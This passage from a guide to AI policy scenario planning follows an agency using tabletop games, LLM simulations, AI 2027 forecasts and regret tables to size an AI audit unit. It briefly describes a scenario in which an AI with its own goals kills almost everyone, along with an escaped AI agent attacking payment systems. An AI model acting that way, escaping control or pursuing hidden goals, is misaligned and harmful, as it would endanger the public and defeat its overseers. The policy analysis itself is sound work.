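A thousand runs measure very precisely what a model does in one game, but Chupilkin's experiment shows that the result may change drastically with a small change to the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an average willingness of 26.8 without the added sentence and 0.06 with it. An analyst who happened to include that sentence could run the model a thousand times and conclude that war was practically impossible, while another analyst with an almost identical prompt would see a real danger of war.

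Using several models reduces only the errors they do not share. The conflict results in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* hold when the researchers leave out any one model, so no single model produced them. But if developers train all their models to favour cooperation, averaging the results from 20 of them will still overstate how cooperative governments are. In Chupilkin's experiment, all 20 models moved in the same direction.

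The agency uses models before and after its game, but not in place of it. Beforehand, it runs the game a hundred times with models to find turns that leave a team with nothing to do and actions that always win. Afterwards, it asks models to suggest reactions that the human players missed, and has people judge whether those reactions are plausible. It does not report how often anything happened in the simulated games, because the director might mistake the figure for a probability.

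### Whether games are worth the trouble

Sceptics complain that games with human players are expensive because they need skilled facilitators and busy people's time, that outsiders see the outcome but not the dozens of small rulings behind it, and that the games persuade people more than the evidence justifies. Armstrong, who favours role-play, expects decision makers to find it compelling because it shows them a vivid and detailed prediction. Players who have spent four hours in one story are especially likely to overestimate how likely it is, as readers of a detailed scenario do.

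The complaint about cost applies more to elaborate games than to simple ones. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one dispute would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description. He could use students as players because expertise made little difference to accuracy. The agency's game needs people who know how governments and developers work, and a single result takes 40 hours of their time.

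Opacity is easier to fix. If the team publishes the players' actions, the facilitators' estimates and the dice rolls, a reader can dispute any ruling. Much of this is uncomfortable to publish, especially when officials have played, but the team can remove names and still publish the decisions.

Games can also fail to persuade people when they should. In New Zealand, managers at an electricity company called Contact Energy acted out how its competitors would behave after the government split up the state-owned generator. The managers ignored the results because they were so different from what they had expected. One of them later told Green that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had cost the company. This is one manager's recollection, and companies are less likely to talk about role-plays that were wrong.

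Practitioners also have a reply that doesn't depend on games being accurate. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Green quotes, argued in 1961 that no straightforward analysis would reveal all the routes and outcomes hidden in a problem, but that people find them by playing it through. This is a good defence of using games to find out what is possible, though not what is likely. The agency's trial run offers a little support for Schelling's argument, since it revealed the missing legislature.

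It also leaves open whether a simpler exercise would have found the same things. The agency can check this by giving its two-page briefing to ten similar people who are not in the game and asking them to spend an hour writing down how each party would respond to the escaped agent. The team then compares their answers with the note-takers' record. If the two are much the same, the afternoon's game produced little that an hour of writing would not have.

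## Revising the scenarios after a game and deciding when to stop

The agency plays its game in January 2027. In the game, after the first attack on payment systems, the leader of the legislature demands a power to block unsafe models, and the head of government gives way. The law is in force by the middle of 2029, although the rival state's developer is only four months behind. The team had ruled out strict rules during a race when it scored the scenarios, so some members want to rewrite *Sprint* the same evening. They should wait, because so far they have seen only one group of ten people do this, in a single game.

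### Tracing each surprise to its source

The team starts by listing every surprise, using the note-takers' record and what the players wrote alone before the debrief. A surprise is anything that differs from the expectations the team wrote down before the game, including expected events that never happened.

Then the team looks for the source of each surprise. If different dice, a longer turn or an extra action would have changed the result, the surprise came from a rule. If another person in the same role would probably have acted differently, it came from the player. Any other surprise may have a plausible cause, which someone should be able to state in one sentence without mentioning the game. The team looks for evidence of that cause outside the game and changes a scenario only if it finds some.

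| Surprise | Probable source | Change to the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer admits foreign auditors after the first attack | The player, who runs the audit agency | None |
| The agency examines no model in the third turn | A rule: it had one action and spent it on recruiting | None |
| The rival state offers a joint pause | Its goal card, which mentions making the other side slow down | None |
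| Strict rules pass during a race | A plausible cause: legislators fear voters more than the rival | One score, after a search for evidence |

The developer let auditors in, which was the result the team most wanted. But the agency's director was playing the chief executive, and admitted in the debrief that it had felt wrong to turn the auditors away. The team leaves open whether a developer would let auditors in, and will give the role to somebody else in the next game.

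The strict rules are harder to dismiss because the second facilitator also let the law pass. The former legislator who demanded it explained that members of the governing party would lose their seats if a second attack came before the election.

Evidence from outside the game is mixed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits slowly taking shape in American state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress, even as the United States competes with China. The AI companies that rehearse the aftermath of a catastrophe also expect politicians to respond with new laws. But the White House accord that followed the summer's incidents has no penalties. The team concludes that rivalry still hinders strict rules, but less than they had thought, and changes the score from −2 to −1.

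The team then repeats the consistency test. With fast progress and rivalry, strict rules now receive +1 and −1, for a total of 0. Light rules also total 0, and a tie counts as consistent. Fast progress and rivalry still score +1 each under strict rules, so the combination of all three passes. *Sprint*, which has light rules, now passes only because of the same tie. The team leaves agreement's score on strict rules at +2, because neither the game nor the evidence covered a world in agreement. If it had lowered that score to +1 as well, slow progress with agreement and light rules would also have passed.

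The writers name the new scenario *Licensed race*. In it, the developers keep racing after the 2029 law, but they must produce test results for their own regulator, and a foreign agency can ask to see them.

### How AI 2027 took shape

The AI Futures Project says it wrote its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the whole draft and started again. In a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026), Eli Lifland dates his first draft to early 2024, more than a year before publication. By the project's count, hundreds of people reviewed the text, and more than a dozen tabletop exercises informed it.

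In the first ending, the leading company keeps racing despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. The group later wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises, in which the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer kind of AI. Lifland recalls that they wanted to know what success would require and worried that a single ending would look too confident. They also tried for some time to write a good ending in which a few months' delay was not enough to make AI safe, but could not find political decisions that seemed realistic. A failed draft like this is worth recording because it shows which assumption the hopeful ending depends on.

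It is hard to tell what the exercises changed. AI 2027 credits them with informing the scenario, but names no event or date that changed because of one. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, lists his changes of mind in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. For example, he now expects governments to fear AI for hacking before they fear it for biological weapons, but he attributes this to work on the scenario in general. The changes with a clear origin came from writing and criticism. The group's separate forecast of AI goals began when the writers had to give their AI a goal and realised they didn't know what it would be. After publication, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal found faults in the model behind the dates, and the group corrected some of those faults.

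Lifland also explains why some parts hardly changed. Adjusting a figure for computing power was easy, but moving the whole takeoff by a year, or making it twice as fast, would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecasts for those dates came late in the project and were mostly explanations of what was already in the story. A team that wants its games to affect the scenario should therefore play them while it is still an outline.

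### How its predictions have held up

AI Futures Project writes a detailed scenario, waits, estimates how fast events are following it, and adjusts its expectations to match. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

The scenario was published in April 2025 and has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months later. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

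The 65 per cent depends on how the group averages its results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. Some predictions were too low and others too high. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while the best score on a coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent instead of the predicted 85. The leading company was predicted to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now puts the lead at two months at most.

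By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimated pace to 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 75 per cent, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Among the story's events, their clearest miss was the prediction that China would decide to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, since they would probably have heard about it if it had happened. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they used showed no increase, though they suspect they chose a poor measure.

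Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved back and forth. According to Lifland, his median date for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, and later slipped to 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his date for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR's findings led the group to bring its dates forward to 2027, and Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause or a new law could delay the events without proving the forecasts wrong.

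Some evidence also counts against the faster dates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at real research work inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released enough detail, whereas METR's findings cover only Anthropic. Both may be right about the company they describe.

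The group evaluates its own work and chose most of the measures it uses. Still, it published numbers in advance that others can check, which few scenario teams do.

### The trouble with one detailed path

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus grants that the future could go exactly as *AI 2027* describes, but considers it vastly more likely that it won't. This is true of any scenario with so many steps, and the *AI 2027* group agrees. In a passage that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group called 2027 the most likely single year, with medians somewhat later, and thought the final stretch could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

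A writer who picks the most likely event at every step will produce a story that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. The writer would leave it out every time, yet it has a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once within two years. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* should have included more strange events, even though critics could then have called each one absurd.

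The criticism is stronger when it concerns how readers understood the scenario. Many took the year in the title as the prediction, and Lifland accepts that the name contributed to this. Marcus reports that a White House adviser felt misled when the date slipped. Marcus's November 2025 verdict that artificial general intelligence was not coming in 2027 now looks premature, but his point about the exact path holds whatever the date. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, placed some events too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the 2021 scenario had American limits on chip exports to China arriving in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

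A second ending only partly helps, because *AI 2027* has the same pace in both endings until the company decides whether to slow down. The agency therefore keeps *Common standard*, although it is less likely according to the latest forecasts.

### Testing a policy by writing the future in which it works

A scenario can also test a single policy proposal. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post by AI Futures Project, suggests that anyone proposing a policy write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already done what best serves its interests given what the others are doing.

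The group lists six weaknesses that this can expose. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may turn out to have no content once someone has to describe a specific day on which it happens. Retraining schemes rely on an analogy with earlier machines, which could not also do the jobs that displaced workers moved into. A plan to win the race against China often doesn't say what to do with the lead. Other plans need a government to ignore its own incentives, contradict their own predictions, or fail to address the main danger. Legal liability, for instance, would do little in the month when a company must choose between running an AI it doesn't trust and losing the race.

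In its scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but then realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. In the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, global rules would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

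Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The group compares it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps the client reject bad offers but is not enough to win the contract. A writer may also gloss over the confusing parts and end up more confident than before, or become attached to one future. One reader objected that some leaders act on impulse and not in their country's interest. The group replied that a writer may include such behaviour but should explain the reason for it.

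The agency's team tries this on the audit unit, using *Licensed race*. In July 2029 a developer releases a model that has passed its home government's test. The agency's auditors get access on the first day, and six weeks later they report that the model suggests wrong doses when a patient's records are incomplete. The report changes nothing because hospitals have already installed the model and the unit has no power over them. The team therefore adds a rule to the proposal that public bodies may use only models the unit has audited. The rule also gives the developer a reason to let the auditors in, which the team had taken for granted in its story. A large developer might still decide that one country's hospitals are not worth the trouble, so the team writes that version too.

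### Choosing by regret

The director can build the full unit now, build it in stages starting with 60 people, or wait. The team gives each option an invented loss between 0 and 10 in each scenario, covering both wasted money and harm from systems that nobody examined.

Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss that any option has in the same scenario. It appears in brackets.

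| Option | *Sprint* (fast, rivalry, light) | *Common standard* (slow, agreement, strict) | *Licensed race* (fast, rivalry, strict) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 4 (0) | 3 (3) | 2 (0) | 3 |
| Build in stages | 5 (1) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 1 |
| Wait | 10 (6) | 0 (0) | 9 (7) | 7 |

The rule is to pick the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is building in stages. Building in stages is not the best choice in any single scenario, but it is always within one point of the best. This result does not depend on exact figures, since the loss from building in stages in *Sprint* would have to rise from 5 to more than 7 before building now did better.

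The rule ignores how likely the scenarios are. Building the full unit now does one point better than building in stages in both fast scenarios and two points worse in the slow one, so it has the lower expected loss if fast progress is more than twice as likely as slow progress. A director who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast should probably build now. Waiting has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of *Common standard* is above roughly 85 per cent.

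An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose somebody suggests buying a private audit firm, with losses of 1, 8 and 2. Its largest regret is 8, so the rule rejects it. But it lowers the smallest loss in *Sprint* to 1, which raises the largest regret of stages to 4. Building now still has a largest regret of 3, so it wins, although neither option has changed. The team should therefore settle the list of options before calculating anything, and leave out any that the director would never approve.

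The rule also doesn't cover futures outside the table, such as *Closed blocs*. The director chooses stages because people still disagree widely about pace. This choice fits thezvi's advice that a plan is poor if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### When to stop

A team can stop when the last round revealed no new cause that would make an actor behave differently, or when the decision no longer changes from one round to the next. If neither happens, the team stops at its deadline. CFG, for example, kept revising its scenarios as AI developed, but accepted no new material after April 2025.

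The agency's last round revealed a new mechanism, that voters' anger can bring strict rules in the middle of a race, but it did not change the decision. In the two scenarios the team had before the game, the largest regret was 1 for building in stages, 3 for building now and 6 for waiting, so building in stages already came first. The team therefore stops here, four weeks before the director's deadline.

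Both of the earlier stopping rules can mislead. A team that invites the same people every time will soon stop finding new mechanisms, even if there are more to find. Before it stops for that reason, it should show the scenarios to somebody who has not seen them and ask what is missing. A team that likes its conclusion may also be slow to look for evidence against it, so it should write down, before another round begins, which result would change the decision. For the agency, that result would be good evidence that fast progress is more than twice as likely as slow progress. Such evidence might come from events during 2027, but it cannot come from another game.

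### Signposts for the second stage

A signpost must appear early enough to act on. The agency needs two years to recruit and wants any further auditors at work by early 2030, so it must decide on the remaining 140 posts in January 2028. It therefore chooses signposts that it can read by 31 December 2027.

The AI Futures Project's list for 2026 gives examples of usable signposts. In its scenario, by the end of that year AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion. The group warned that some measures, such as the length of coding task an AI can complete, become harder to interpret as AI improves. Even with these numbers, it did not expect to know by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

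| What the agency watches | Threshold by 31 December 2027 | Scenario it points to | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Up by more than 22 points in the year | *Sprint* or *Licensed race* | Approve 140 posts if the next signpost agrees |
| Share of a leading developer's research that AI leads | Above 50 per cent | *Sprint* or *Licensed race* | Approve 140 posts if the previous signpost agrees |
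| Agreement between the leading states | A signed text with common tests | *Common standard* | Stay at 60 people |
| A law to block unsafe models | A bill passes one chamber in a developer's home country | *Licensed race* | Hire people who can check a regulator's test results |
| Access for foreign auditors | Two refusals in a row | *Sprint* | Audit how developers test, instead of the models |

Lifland and colleagues put the index's growth at 15 points a year in August 2026, so 22 points would be about one and a half times as fast. Neither of the first two measures is reliable alone, and the team requires both because it rates an unnecessary full unit as twice as bad as a late one. If the two measures disagree, the director asks METR or a similar group what it has seen inside the companies.

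An official outside the unit will take the readings, because the head of the unit stands to gain 140 more staff. In February 2027 the director approves the first 60 posts and the rule on public bodies, and signs a page that lists the thresholds. The page also lists one event that would reopen the decision before the end of the year: an attack by an AI agent that shuts down a public service in the agency's country.
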